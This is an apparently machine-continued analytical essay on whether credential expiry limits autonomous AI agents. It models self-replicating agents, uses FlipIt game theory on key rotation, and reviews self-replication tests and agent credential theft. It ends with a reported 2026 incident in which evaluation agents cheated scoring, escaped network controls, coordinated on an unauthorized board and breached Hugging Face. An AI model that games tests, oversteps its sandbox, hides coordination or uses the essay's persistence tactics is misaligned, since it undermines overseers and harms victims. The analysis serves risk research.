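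If 90% of agents get through their first monthly renewal, the share still running after 12 renewals depends on whether all agents face the same risk. If each agent has a 90% chance at every renewal, 28% will still be running. If nine in ten use a service that always renews them and the tenth uses one that never does, 90% will still be running. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to watch the same agents renew several times. METR's tasks are not credential renewals, so its data can't be used to tell which case is closer to the truth.

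### Copies that make more copies

An agent with spare copies can survive the loss of one. Biologists model populations like this with a linear birth-death process, in which each member reproduces and dies independently of the others. Here, each working copy produces another at rate b per day and stops at rate d per day. If d is 1/30, a copy lasts 30 days on average.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, apply a similar model to AI agents, in which losses can include credentials that expire at a constant rate. They count a copy only if it is running and can help add more copies, so weights on an idle disk don't count.

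Suppose b is 0.05, so that each copy produces another every 20 days on average. According to *Some stochastic models for structured populations* (2015), the next event for any copy is a birth with probability b/(b + d), here 60%, and a death with probability 40%. Let q be the chance that one copy and all its descendants eventually die out. Either the copy stops first, or it becomes two copies whose descendants must all die out too:

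q = 0.4 + 0.6q²

The solutions are 1 and 2/3, and the smaller one is the chance of extinction. This chance is d/b whenever b is greater than d. An agent that starts with n copies goes extinct only if all n families die out, which happens with probability (d/b)ⁿ. When d/b is 2/3, this is 67% for one copy, 13% for five and 1.7% for ten.

If the replacement rate b is no greater than the lapse rate d, extinction is certain. *Extinction times for a birth-death process with weak competition* (Sagitov and Shaimerdenova, 2012) gives formulas for the time to extinction. The table applies them to an agent that starts with one copy and has d = 1/30.

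| New copies per copy per day (b) | Chance of eventual extinction | Average time to extinction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 30 days |
| 0.02 | 100% | 46 days |
| 0.03 | 100% | 77 days |
| 1/30 (equal to d) | 100% | Infinite |
| 0.05 | 67% | Infinite |

While b is below d, replacement only extends the agent's life. Starting with more copies helps, but not by much. When b is 0.02, an agent that starts with ten copies lasts about 160 days on average, and one that starts with 100 lasts about 320.

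When b equals d, half of the families that start with one copy die out within 30 days and 92% within a year. The average lifetime is infinite only because a very small number of families last extremely long. *Biological applications of the theory of birth-and-death processes*, by Novozhilov, Karev and Koonin, uses this kind of case to show that averages can mislead, because the average population size stays constant although every population eventually dies out.

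When b is above d, the limit can disappear, and the risk of dying out is highest early on. With b at 0.05, about 61% of families that start with one copy die out by day 90. The rest have about a 15% chance of dying out later.

The copying model fits accounts only if each account helps the agent get more of them. A single agent that opens accounts one after another may gain them at the same rate whether it holds two or 20. Suppose it gains accounts at an average rate of a per day, each account lasts T days, and the agent stops when it has none left. Starting with one account, its expected life is (e^(aT) − 1)/a days, where e is about 2.718. With 30-day accounts, the expected life is about 70 days for an agent that gains one every 20 days, and about five and a half years for an agent that gains one every five days. Expected life rises very quickly with a, but it is always finite. To remove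 the limit, the replacement rate has to grow with the number of accounts the agent already holds.

### Spawning faster than copies lapse

Qu and colleagues state a similar condition for agents that can replicate. Persistence becomes practical, they write, when an agent's spawn rate exceeds its takedown rate:

λ_spawn > λ_takedown

They have in mind hosts and platforms that shut copies down. Replacing the takedown rate with the lapse rate extends their argument to credentials that lapse by themselves. In the copying model, the condition becomes b > d.

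The extension mostly favors the agent. A growing number of copies might lead defenders to work harder, but it doesn't make any key expire sooner.

A small group of copies can still die out when b exceeds d. If b is 50% higher than d, a line that starts with a single copy has a 67% chance of dying out. That figure depends partly on the assumption that a copy can stop at any moment. If every copy lasts exactly 30 days, as it might with a fixed-term key, the chance falls to about 42%. The threshold stays the same, because each copy must still produce more than one other on average before it stops.

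When copies stop only because their credentials expire, d is 1/T, so the condition becomes bT > 1. An agent that makes a copy every 20 days meets it with 30-day keys, since each copy produces 1.5 others on average. With 10-day keys, each copy produces only 0.5 others on average, and an agent that starts with one copy lasts about 14 days on average. Whether an agent meets the condition can therefore depend on which issuer it uses.

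### Which agents expiry still limits

The models support different readings of the claim that replacement cancels expiry, depending on the agent.

For an agent that never gets a replacement, the expiry date sets the limit directly, so expiry limits at least some agents.

Expiry sets a limit that depends on the rates if an agent keeps one working copy and sometimes fails to renew, or if its copies multiply no faster than they lapse. Doubling the term doubles the agent's expected life in the renewal model, and can more than double it in the copying model by letting copies multiply faster than they lapse.

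When b is greater than d, the models support the view that expiry stops limiting agents that are capable enough, with two qualifications. First, the chance of extinction, (d/b)ⁿ, shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero, so shorter terms always make some difference, though it is large for an agent with one copy and negligible for an agent with 100. Second, how capable an agent must be depends on the term. If issuers can shorten their terms, no fixed level of skill guarantees that expiry won't limit an agent, although shorter terms would also inconvenience the issuers' other customers.

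### When accounts and machines run short

Both models assume an endless supply of new accounts and machines. In practice, an agent might run out of services that will accept it, or its copies might compete for the same paid work. Crawley and Tanaka acknowledge that their model assumes no such scarcity.

Sagitov and Shaimerdenova add competition to the birth-death process, so that each member's death rate rises with the number of others. Extinction then becomes certain even when b is greater than d, but it can take an extremely long time. With b at 0.05 and d at 1/30 again, if competition stops growth at about 20 copies, an agent that starts with 20 lasts about 11 years on average. With room for 100 copies, the average is more than ten million years. Competition therefore matters most to an agent that can support only a few copies.

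Botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices such as routers and security cameras, provide some real-world evidence. Some spread by themselves, and Böck, Sundermann and colleagues (2023) tracked two of these, Hajime and Mozi, for eight months in *The End of the Canonical IoT Botnet*. Hajime does not survive a reboot, so it depends on infecting the device again. A reboot is rather like a lapse, since the owner may restart the device for an unrelated reason.

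Hajime had received no updates since 2018, but it was still running on about 14,000 devices a day in 2022 and early 2023. On average, it lost only 11.5 more devices a day than it gained. Böck and colleagues attribute most of this turnover to reboots. They also note that botnets of this type find vulnerable devices very quickly, so most new infections are probably devices that have just come online or restarted. Hajime seems to have kept going because it could replace its losses quickly, and stopped growing because it had few new devices left to infect.

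The same data show that assuming a constant loss rate can be badly wrong. If every infection had the same chance of ending each hour, the mean lifetime would be about 1.4 times the median. Hajime infections had a median lifetime of 5.55 hours and a mean of 96.7 hours, which is 17 times as long. Most ended within hours, while a minority lasted for weeks or more. An agent's accounts could vary just as much, and their average life would then be a poor guide to how soon a typical account will fail.

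The supply of targets can also change over time. *Internet malware propagation* (2026) models malware on a network that devices join and leave, where recovered devices can become vulnerable again. The equivalent for an agent would be a service that tightens its sign-up checks and later relaxes them.

### When copies fail together

The copying model also assumes that each copy fails independently. But retiring the AI model they run on can stop every copy at once, and keys that an agent bought on the same day may expire together.

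Shared failures limit how much spare copies can help. If each month brings a 1% chance of an event that stops every copy, the agent's expected life can't be more than 100 months, no matter how many copies it has or how fast it makes them.

Ecologists have studied this problem in animals. In *Stochastic models of population extinction*, Ovaskainen and Meerson (2010) explain that the average time to extinction grows exponentially with the number of animals the environment can support, provided the environment is stable. If conditions vary strongly for the whole population at once, the time to extinction grows much more slowly, as a power of that number. If the bad periods last long enough, a larger population gains no advantage. *Stationary moments, diffusion limits, and extinction times for logistic growth* (2017) compares sudden catastrophes with continuous random variation and finds that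 catastrophes generally carry a much higher risk of extinction. A model retirement is closer to a catastrophe, so ten copies that depend on one provider are probably much less safe than the 1.7% figure suggests.

### When copies help each other

So far, b has been the same for every copy, however many there are. Crawley and Tanaka consider what happens if agents work together to get new machines and accounts, so that larger groups succeed more often. A group that is too small then shrinks, while a larger group of equally skilled agents grows.

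In one example, 16 agents succeed in 10% of their joint attempts to add members, but need to succeed in 20% to replace their losses. Each doubling of the group cuts its chance of failure by about 2.4%, so the group would need more than about 463 agents to grow.

This threshold depends heavily on how well the agents cooperate. If coordination wastes some of their effort, the threshold rises to about 1,714 agents. If agents in large groups get in each other's way, only groups of about 761 to 2,610 agents grow, and larger ones shrink.

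Crawley and Tanaka also estimate the benefit of cooperation from OpenAI's results for groups of one, four and 16 agents on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of finding working attacks on known software flaws. In the 463-agent example, their lowest estimate gives a threshold of roughly 1,800 agents and their highest gives roughly 90. Each estimate rests on only three group sizes, and the test did not involve adding new agents, so we can't tell from these figures how large a real group would have to be. But if cooperation works this way, testing whether one agent can replace its credentials would not be enough to tell whether expiry limits a thousand agents.

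## What contests over stolen keys and passwords show about regular expiry

The rate models take as given how often an agent's credentials lapse and how often it replaces them. In practice, issuers choose how long their credentials last, and an agent can decide whether a replacement is worth obtaining. Security researchers have studied a similar contest, in which a company keeps changing its keys and a thief keeps stealing them.

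### The FlipIt game

*FlipIt* (van Dijk, Juels and colleagues, 2013) presents a well-known model of this contest, in which a defender and an attacker both want to control one resource, such as a password or a secret key. Each move deducts a fixed amount from that player's score and gives them control until the other player moves. Neither player sees the other's moves, and the only way to find out who is in control is to move, so players waste some moves on a resource they already hold.

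A player's benefit is the share of time it spends in control minus the average cost of its moves:

benefit = share of time in control − k × moves per day

Here k is the number of days of control deducted for each move. Suppose k is 10, and an attacker holds the resource 60% of the time and moves once every 40 days. Its benefit is 0.6 − 10/40 = 0.35. An attacker that never moves has a benefit of zero, so quitting is better than playing with a negative benefit.

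We can treat scheduled expiry as the defender's move. If an issuer's keys last 30 days, the issuer takes access back every 30 days, and the agent moves by getting a replacement. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest applying the game to key changes and password resets, but they do not discuss AI agents, so extending it to agents is an inference. The simplest version, in which both players move at regular intervals, is still in use. *BG-FlipIn* (2025), for example, builds on it to model attacks involving company insiders.

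The comparison with AI agents is imperfect. An agent that opens its own account takes nothing from anyone, and the issuer may welcome the business. A FlipIt player that has lost control can always move to retake it, but an agent that has lost its only model key can't. The defender's move in FlipIt always takes control from the attacker, whereas an agent that renews early never loses access.

### How short a term makes an attacker quit

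If keys expire often enough, stealing replacements takes an attacker more effort than the keys are worth. *Defending Against the Unknown Enemy* (Bowers, van Dijk and colleagues, 2012) gives two thresholds for how often a defender that replaces keys at regular intervals must do so. Which threshold applies depends on whether the attacker is adaptive, meaning that it finds out when the defender last replaced the keys.

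Suppose regaining access takes as much effort as ten days of use is worth to an attacker. An adaptive attacker can replace each key as soon as it expires and use the new one for its whole term. If keys last less than ten days, each one is worth less than the effort of getting it, so the attacker does better by quitting.

A non-adaptive attacker doesn't know how much of the current term is left. A key stolen at a random moment works for half a term on average, so the attacker quits when terms are shorter than 20 days. In general, an adaptive attacker quits if the defender moves more than 1/k times a day, and a non-adaptive one if the defender moves more than 1/(2k) times a day.

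The table applies van Dijk and colleagues' formulas to an attacker with k = 10. It assumes that the non-adaptive attacker knows how long keys last but not when they change.

| Term of each key | Adaptive attacker | Non-adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | Quits | Quits |
| 15 days | In control almost always, benefit 0.33 | Quits |
| 30 days | In control almost always, benefit 0.67 | In control 59% of the time, benefit 0.18 |

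Most AI agents would be adaptive, since services usually show when a key expires. To make such an agent quit, an issuer would therefore need keys that expire in less than ten days, although 19 days would be short enough for an agent that didn't know the schedule.

Bowers and colleagues work through an example with a company that has 10,000 keys. Stealing all of them costs an attacker $10,000, and each stolen key earns the attacker $4 a year, or $40,000 a year for all of them. The attacker recovers the cost in three months, so the company can make the attack unprofitable by changing every key slightly more often than that. If the attacker can't tell when the keys change, changing them every six months is enough. Changing a key costs about $1, so the three-month schedule costs about $4 per key per year, compared with the roughly $200 a year that a stolen key costs the company. All of these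 amounts are rough estimates.

The company could wait longer between key changes if a theft might be detected. In a second version of the example, a cloud provider looks after the keys and has a one in 10,000 chance of detecting the theft of any one key. If the attacker takes all 10,000 keys, the provider has about a 63% chance of detecting at least one theft, and the attacker gains nothing if it does. With this chance of detection, the company needs to change its keys only every 248 days.

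For an AI agent, being good at getting new credentials mostly means having a low k, the minimum length of use that makes getting one worthwhile. If an hour of use justifies opening a new account, the agent will keep opening them unless keys last less than an hour. Issuers do use tokens that short, but programs usually renew them automatically with almost no effort or expense. In that case, k is close to zero, and no practical expiry period would make the agent quit. The threshold is useful only at a step that requires money or effort from the agent, such as a payment or an identity check.

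### Costs to the issuer

Short terms also make the issuer and its honest customers spend time and money. Van Dijk and colleagues find that the side that must spend more on each move ends up with no benefit when both sides move at regular intervals, neither sees the other's timing, and each has chosen its best rate given the other's.

Suppose a move costs the issuer one day's worth of access and the agent ten days' worth. The issuer then moves every 20 days and the agent every 200. The agent has access 5% of the time, which is worth exactly what its moves cost. With the costs reversed, the agent moves every 20 days and has access 95% of the time.

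The difficulty of the attacker's moves relative to the defender's therefore matters a lot. Bowers and colleagues advise defenders to make their own moves easy and the attacker's hard, for example by splitting a secret among several servers so that a thief has to break into all of them. An identity check at every renewal would make renewal harder for an agent, but it would also annoy every legitimate customer, so it helps the issuer only if it is much more trouble for the agent than for customers.

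### Expiry dates that an agent can predict

A regular schedule is a bad defense if the attacker can learn it and has the resources to follow it. The attacker moves right after the defender each time and keeps control almost all the time. This is why the adaptive attacker in the table does so well with 15-day keys, while the non-adaptive one gives up.

Bowers and colleagues apply this to companies that make employees change their email passwords every 90 days. They assume that control of an account is worth about $2 a day, that a reset costs the company $17, and that an attacker can buy a stolen password for $4 to $30. Since 90 days of control is worth $180, the attacker can easily afford to buy the new password after every reset, and the company gets almost no control for the money it spends on resets.

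They recommend resetting passwords at random intervals instead. In the version that van Dijk and colleagues analyze most fully, the chance of a change is the same every day, so knowing the date of the last change doesn't help the attacker predict the next. With k = 10 and changes every 20 days on average, the attacker's best plan is to move about every 34 days, which gives it control 48% of the time. With changes exactly every 20 days, an adaptive attacker would have control almost all the time.

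A small difference in the attacker's cost can greatly change the best random schedule. In the email example, if a stolen password costs the attacker $18, the company does best by changing passwords every 66 days on average and accepting that the attacker will often be in control. At $20, it should change them every ten days on average, because that is now enough to make the attacker quit.

Random timing can protect less well than regular timing against an attacker that learns nothing about when the defender moves. *FlipThem*, by Laszka, Horvath and colleagues, gives an example in which the attacker needs both of two resources. With the same average rates, the attacker's benefit is 0.27 if the defender moves at random times and 0.05 if it moves at regular intervals.

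Random expiry dates would help less against AI agents than FlipIt suggests, because a FlipIt attacker doesn't notice that it has lost control until it spends resources on another move. An agent notices as soon as a request fails. Van Dijk and colleagues recognize this problem with passwords, which an attacker can test by trying to log in. Failed logins may prompt an investigation, but an ordinary request with an expired key probably won't attract much attention. If an agent's keys last 20 days on average and the effort of getting each one equals the value of ten days' use, the agent can replace each key when it fails and still benefit overall.

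Random expiry dates could hurt the early renewer, which relied on knowing when its key would expire. Without that date, it might lose its only key before it had a replacement, a risk that FlipIt does not model. Honest customers' programs would also stop without warning, so issuers are unlikely to adopt random expiry for ordinary API keys.

### An agent that will pay any price

The drop-out results assume that the attacker wants to gain more than it spends. An agent determined to keep running might buy a replacement credential at a loss, as long as it has the money, so its budget would matter more than what it gains from the credential.

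Suppose access earns an agent $5 a day and a replacement key costs $50, or ten days' earnings. If keys last nine days, the agent earns $45 from each one and then pays $50 for the next. FlipIt predicts that it will quit. But if it has a working key and $500 in savings, and only cares about surviving, it can continue for about 900 days. With five-day keys it lasts 105 days, and with one-day keys it lasts 12. Doubling its savings would roughly double each of these times.

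The ten-day threshold still matters for this agent, even though an issuer can't make it give up. With keys that last ten days or more, the agent at least breaks even and can continue indefinitely. An issuer can bankrupt it by setting shorter terms, because it then loses money on every key.

An agent's owner might also place little value on the agent's survival, or the agent might be working on a task whose payoff comes at the end. In either case, its daily earnings would be a poor measure of what access is worth to it. An agent that expects $10,000 for finishing a job next month could sensibly pay $50 a day for access until then.

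The usual form of FlipIt has no budget. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for FlipIt Security Game* (2020) notes that players can move as often as they wish and suggests a limit as an extension. Zhang, Zheng and Shroff had already added one in *Defending Against Stealthy Attacks on Multiple Nodes with Limited Resources* (2015). In their version, each player has to protect or attack many separate resources, and a cap limits how much it can do at once across all of them. The cap applies in addition to the cost of each move, so a player may have to pass up moves whose benefit would exceed their cost.

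This version is closer to an agent's situation because the attacker can see when the defender has moved, the defender can't see what the attacker has done, and each attack takes time to succeed. A cap could limit money or something that money doesn't easily buy. If an agent can pass only one identity check a week and each account lasts 30 days, it can keep only about four accounts going, however much each one is worth to it.

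### Spare accounts and things an agent needs together

Laszka and colleagues extend FlipIt to several resources and ask whether the defender should refresh them all at once or each on its own schedule. The defender should refresh them independently if the attacker needs all of them, but should generally refresh them together if the attacker needs only one.

An agent with spare accounts needs only one that works. If it has three that expire on different days, it will usually have at least one working account. If all three expire on the same day, it has none until it opens another. Suppose each account's lapses and replacements happen at random times and at equal rates, and the agent replaces each account separately. According to Laszka and colleagues' formulas, the agent has at least one working account 87.5% of the time if the accounts lapse independently and 75% of the time if they lapse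 together.

The difference could be much larger for an AI agent, because the formulas assume it can still act when it has no account left. The two-key agent, for example, would have stopped for good if both its keys had expired on day 30.

Money, a machine and an identity are different because an agent may need all three at once. If they lapse on separate dates, each lapse interrupts the agent, whereas a shared date causes only one interruption. At the same rates as before, an agent that replaces all three in one go has all of them working 50% of the time if they lapse together, but only 25% of the time if they lapse independently.

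These results change somewhat when some resources cost the defender far more to refresh than others. If the attacker needs only one resource, Laszka and colleagues then recommend coordinating the refreshes but refreshing some resources more often than others.

An agent's model provider, hosting company and bank set their expiry terms without coordinating, so the things the agent needs together will mostly lapse at different times. FlipThem recommends this schedule to a defender. The lack of coordination helps the agent when it holds spare accounts, because keys from three providers are unlikely to expire on the same day unless the agent bought them together. One provider could make all its customers' keys expire on the first of the month, but an agent could keep a spare key from another provider.

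Real agents have mixed needs. An agent might need only one of its three model keys, but also need a server and a way to pay. *FlipDyn in Graphs* (2024) lists several later versions of FlipThem, including one based on how many resources a player controls and one that limits how often players can move. Even simple cases may have no stable answer. When Laszka and colleagues let the two sides take turns choosing the best reply to each other with two resources, the strategies usually kept cycling.

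An agent that renews early avoids most of these interruptions, whether or not its expiry dates coincide. Separate dates still give it more to keep track of, but if the dates coincide, it has to pay for everything in the same week, which may be harder if it has little savings.

### What regular password changes achieve

FlipIt assumes that changing a password forces an attacker to repeat the full effort of stealing the new one. But people often choose new passwords that resemble their old ones, which makes the next theft much easier.

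Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, studied password expiration at the University of North Carolina, whose central login system made users change their passwords every three months. The university gave them 51,141 passwords from 10,374 closed accounts, in the scrambled form its system stored. The researchers cracked 31,075 of them, then analyzed the 7,752 accounts where they had cracked at least one password that the user later replaced.

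A program started with an old password from each account and tried to find a later one by making small changes, such as altering a digit or moving a group of characters. The researchers used four-fifths of the accounts to work out which changes to try first and tested the program on the remaining fifth, repeating this until they had tested every account.

The program found the later password in about 41% of accounts, in under three seconds each on average. This assumes an attacker with unlimited guesses, such as one working on a copy of an encrypted file. Many websites lock an account after a few wrong guesses, but when the program tried a smaller set of changes to the old password, it still found the later one in 17% of accounts, with fewer than five guesses on average.

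Users who had made small changes before tended to do so again. The program found a later password for 63% of accounts where an earlier change had fitted its patterns. Strong passwords were not reliably safer. When accounts were grouped into fifths by password strength, the program succeeded on 54% of the weakest fifth, 22% of the next, and 40% to 44% of each of the three strongest. The researchers suggest that people who have worked to invent a good password may not want to do it again three months later.

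The 41% figure leaves out about a quarter of the accounts, mostly because the researchers couldn't crack any of their passwords. People with passwords that hard to crack might also choose less predictable replacements, so the figure for all accounts could be lower. The study measured only how easily someone with an old password can find the new one, and did not compare break-ins at organizations with and without forced changes. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Paper* (2012) pointed out that nobody had the data for that comparison, so it was hard to tell whether forced changes did any good.

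Regular password changes do little to stop an attacker that is still guessing. If all passwords are equally likely and the attacker has time to try every one, it is certain to find a password that never changes, but it still has about a 63% chance if the user changes the password at random before every guess. An attacker with time to try only a tenth of the possibilities has a 10% chance without any changes and a 9.5% chance with constant ones. Changing the password every few months would make even less difference, and this benefit, minor at best, has to outweigh the time users spend on new passwords and the risk that they will write them down or pick simpler ones.

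Since July 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has forbidden services from making users change their passwords periodically. Under its *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, services must force a change only if there is evidence that someone has compromised the password. The previous version advised against periodic changes, but services that want to comply with the new one can make no exceptions.

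NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) still require people to log in again after a set period, even if they have been active throughout. The recommended maximum is 30 days at the lowest of three security levels and 24 hours at the middle one. At the highest level, a 12-hour maximum is mandatory, and logging in requires a cryptographic key that cannot be copied off its device.

At the lowest level, an intruder who knows the password can log in again, so FlipIt's k is close to zero and the 30-day limit achieves little. At the highest level, the intruder needs the device itself every 12 hours. An AI agent working in a person's account could likewise enter a saved password by itself, but might have to wait for the person to use the device.

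### Random keys and how they leak

The password results don't carry over directly to AI agents, because most agents' credentials are long random strings. If a service generates each key independently, the old key gives no clue to the new one, so anyone who had the old key has to get the new one by some means other than guessing.

How hard it is for an agent to replace an expired key depends on how it got the old one. Suppose a developer accidentally includes a key in a forum post and an agent finds it. Once the key expires, the post is useless to the agent. But if the agent can read the file where a company stores its current key, it can read the new key there after every change. Even if the first theft was difficult, each later one takes almost no effort. Expiry would then stop the agent only if the company also cut off the agent's access to the file.

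Van Dijk and colleagues sketch a version of FlipIt in which each side can choose between a move that takes less effort but doesn't always work and one that takes more effort. For example, a defender can patch a computer or reinstall all of its software. Reinstalling removes an attacker who got in through a flaw nobody knew about, but patching doesn't. Replacing a key while the thief can still read the file where it's stored is like patching, because the defender makes the effort without regaining control.

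In some systems, a thief can use the old key to get the new one, even though both look random. For example, a thief can exchange a stolen refresh token for new tokens, just as its owner can. Some cryptographic systems compute each new key from the one before. Van Dijk and colleagues mention forward-secure protocols, which protect past keys, but not future ones, if a thief steals the current key. Other designs protect both but need a second party to take part in each update.

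An agent with its own account doesn't need a leaked key. It can log in and create a new one in a few seconds, as long as the account is still open and someone is paying the bill. Short expiry therefore protects much better against a stranger who found a key once than against the agent that the key was issued to.

Unlike NIST's approach of changing a password when there is evidence of compromise, regular expiry works on thefts that nobody has noticed. But to end an agent's access for good, someone usually has to find and close the account, or find and block the route that the keys came through.

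## How well AI agents can open accounts and obtain access

An agent that needs a new credential can try to open an account with a service that doesn't check its customers' identities, open one with a service that does, or use somebody else's credential. Each route is difficult for a different reason, so a capable agent may be able to replace an expired credential by one route but not by another.

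### What makes each route difficult

Many online services ask a new customer for little more than an email address and a way to pay, so the main obstacle for an agent is the price. Suppose opening an account costs an agent $1 and a day of access is worth $5 to it. In FlipIt's terms, k is 0.2 days, so the agent would give up only if it had to open a new account more often than about every five hours. It rarely has to, since an account holder can usually create a new key for free. The agent must still pay for what it uses, and many providers limit how much a new customer can spend at first. An agent that loses an old account with a high limit may need several new ones to get the same computing power.

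AI agents have no legal identity, so an agent can pass an identity check only if someone lends it theirs or it deceives the service with stolen or forged documents. Genuine documents are much scarcer than email addresses because each belongs to one person. A service that has closed an account can also refuse to open another in the same name.

Services usually check identity once, when someone opens an account. After that, an agent can replace expired keys without showing any documents, unless the service closes the account or asks for new proof of identity, as banks sometimes do. Identity checks therefore hardly affect an agent whose key has expired, though they are a serious obstacle if it has lost its account.

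Some agents never face the check because an operator who has already passed it connects them to the account. An agent that already controls a verified account when its operator abandons it does not need to pass the check. For its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, examined more than 1,000 public connectors that let AI systems use financial tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of new connectors let the AI take actions such as transferring assets, rather than only read data. The institute relied on the publishers' descriptions and did not test whether the connectors worked.

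An agent with a stolen or leaked credential doesn't have to pay or show documents, because the owner has already done so. But the owner may notice and cancel the credential. Some thieves sell credentials instead of using them, and The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow*, summarizing research by Google, reports that marketplace prices more than doubled in 2026. Prices may have risen because more criminals want access to AI services or because fewer stolen credentials are for sale. Either way, a buyer has to get more use out of each one. If access is worth $5 a day, a rise from $25 to $50 means that a credential has to last ten days instead of five to pay for itself. An agent that steals credentials itself doesn't pay the market price, so the increase affects it much less.

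### Tests of self-replication

Researchers have tested whether agents can open accounts and obtain computing power as part of studying whether an AI system could copy itself to new machines and keep the copies running. The UK AI Security Institute uses RepliBench, a set of 20 tasks that include passing the identity checks financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

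The institute has reported results over time for 11 of the tasks. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The 11 tasks cover getting hold of a model's weights, obtaining computing power, copying the model onto it and staying there, so a model could score 60% overall and still fail every identity check.

The institute also compared the five highest-scoring models at different stages in the third quarter of 2025. They did best at obtaining computing power and money, and struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and keep access to them. An agent that calls a hosted model and needs to replace an expired key relies mainly on being able to obtain computing power and money, so its chances may be better than the overall score suggests. But the argument is about how long an agent lasts, and a new server helps only while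 the agent can keep access to it.

According to the institute, the models it tested were "unlikely to succeed in real-world conditions". One reason is that a real agent would have to complete several steps in a row without anyone noticing. If each of four steps has a 60% chance of success, the chance of completing all four is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. If attempts are independent, allowing three at each step raises the chance of completing any one step to about 94%, and all four to about 77%.

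Attempts may not be independent, though. In METR's data, an agent's repeated runs on one task usually all succeeded or all failed. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models given hacking exercises similarly tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they failed to correct their mistakes or change their approach after an error. An agent like that gains little from starting to look for a new key a week early, since it may spend the week repeating an approach that doesn't work.

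Another reason for caution is that the institute's tasks are simplified versions of what an agent would have to do in the real world. Researchers can't reasonably defraud a real bank to test an AI model, and a simulated identity check is unlikely to include everything a bank might do, such as comparing an application with earlier frauds or freezing the account a week later when the payments look odd.

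The institute acknowledges that its scores may also underestimate what models can do at their best. The newest models in its report came out in October 2025, so today's best models would probably score higher. Models might also have underperformed on purpose, but the institute searched more than 2,700 test records and found none in which a model reasoned about doing so. It also found no evidence of models trying to replicate without being told to.

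Other organizations have run self-replication tests, including the nonprofit Palisade Research, which published results in May 2026. The test closest to repeated expiry may be one that Liu and colleagues at the Shanghai AI Laboratory added in February 2026. It examines whether models set up complete, working copies of themselves on other machines while under persistent threat of termination and with limited resources. If someone shuts down an agent's server every day, the agent needs to have the next one ready, much as it would if the server's rent ran out every day.

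Such a test differs from credential expiry in two ways. An agent can often learn an expiry date in advance, but a termination may come without warning. An agent that already has access to other machines can also copy itself to them without opening an account, so it could do well on the test and still be unable to rent a server from a company that checks identities. A test like this could measure the effect of expiry directly if the servers stopped on known dates and the agent had to apply for every replacement.

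### Machines and models that belong to victims

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a 2026 operation in which criminals used AI agents to steal thousands of credentials in less than six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*, the attacker first broke into an organization's cloud systems, then built the agents from an AI coding chatbot and a set of written instructions. The agents handled technical problems without an operator. The victim's cloud supplied the computing power, and the traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's network addresses.

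The agents stole thousands of credentials in under six hours, or more than 300 an hour. Many may have been useless for running an agent, but if only one in 100 gave access to a machine or a paid AI account, the agents would have collected at least 20 substitutes. Expiry would hardly have slowed the theft, since even AWS's temporary credentials last longer than six hours by default. John Hultquist, the chief analyst at Google's group, told The Hacker News that criminals will turn to attacks that are too fast for defenders to respond to (*Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026).

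This is good evidence that agents can collect other people's credentials quickly, but weaker evidence that an unsupervised agent could use them to keep itself running. A person obtained the first machine, wrote the instructions and presumably decided what to do with the credentials. An agent on its own would also have to work out which credentials could keep it running and start using those before the owners reacted.

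An attacker can use one credential to obtain much larger resources. In another of Google's cases, as The National CIO Review describes it, an attacker used a leaked GitHub token to set up AI services and powerful computers inside a victim's cloud, then looked for more graphics processors, the chips that run AI models. The victim would normally get the bill for this computing power. If the token had expired the next day, the attacker could no longer have used it to add machines, but the existing ones might well have kept running, much like the leftover jobs that Zhu and Wang describe.

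Some attackers also avoid needing a model key. The Hacker News reports that Google suspects a hacking group with links to China of breaking into cloud systems and running an open-weight model there, one whose parameters anyone can download. This kept the group's activity hidden from the companies that monitor the use of their hosted models. An agent run this way has no model account to lose and no rent to pay. It runs until the owner of the machines finds it or shuts them down for some other reason.

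An agent can also look for models that their owners have left open to the internet. In *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (October 2026), Fadilpašić reported on a malicious agent that searched for exposed models to hijack and recruited other agents into a cryptocurrency mining operation. A hijacked model runs on its owner's computing power. If it accepts requests from anyone, there is no credential to expire, and access ends only when the owner secures the model or takes it offline. The agent could lose any one model this way, but if it can find others, it doesn't depend on any one owner's carelessness.

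### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

Unlike the criminals' agents, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 chose to do so themselves. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models were running in internal cybersecurity evaluations with reduced safeguards. They bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet and also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure.

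Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed an attack by AI agents on Hugging Face from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 records of individual runs. The agents were taking an evaluation that asked each of them to exploit a flaw in a piece of software, but a design mistake made some of the tasks impossible. Many of the agents with impossible tasks looked for a way to cheat. On July 8, they began using a message board, which they had set up without permission, to share what they had found. About 1,200 agents eventually used it, and on July 11 about 700 of them were attacking Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the evaluation scored their work.

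When one approach to deceiving the scoring system seemed unlikely to work, these agents divided into groups to try others, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some took part in experiments that could have made them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the rest. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. This supports Crawley and Tanaka's suggestion that a group may obtain resources its members could not get separately. It also suggests that the inflexibility of the models Liu and colleagues tested is a poor guide to what newer ones can do.

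The agents used several kinds of access that belonged to other people. OpenAI says that in one example a model combined stolen credentials with previously unknown software flaws to run its own code on Hugging Face's servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that they also affected four accounts on four other services. Two of those accounts only let them read data, so a working credential may not give an agent the access it needs.

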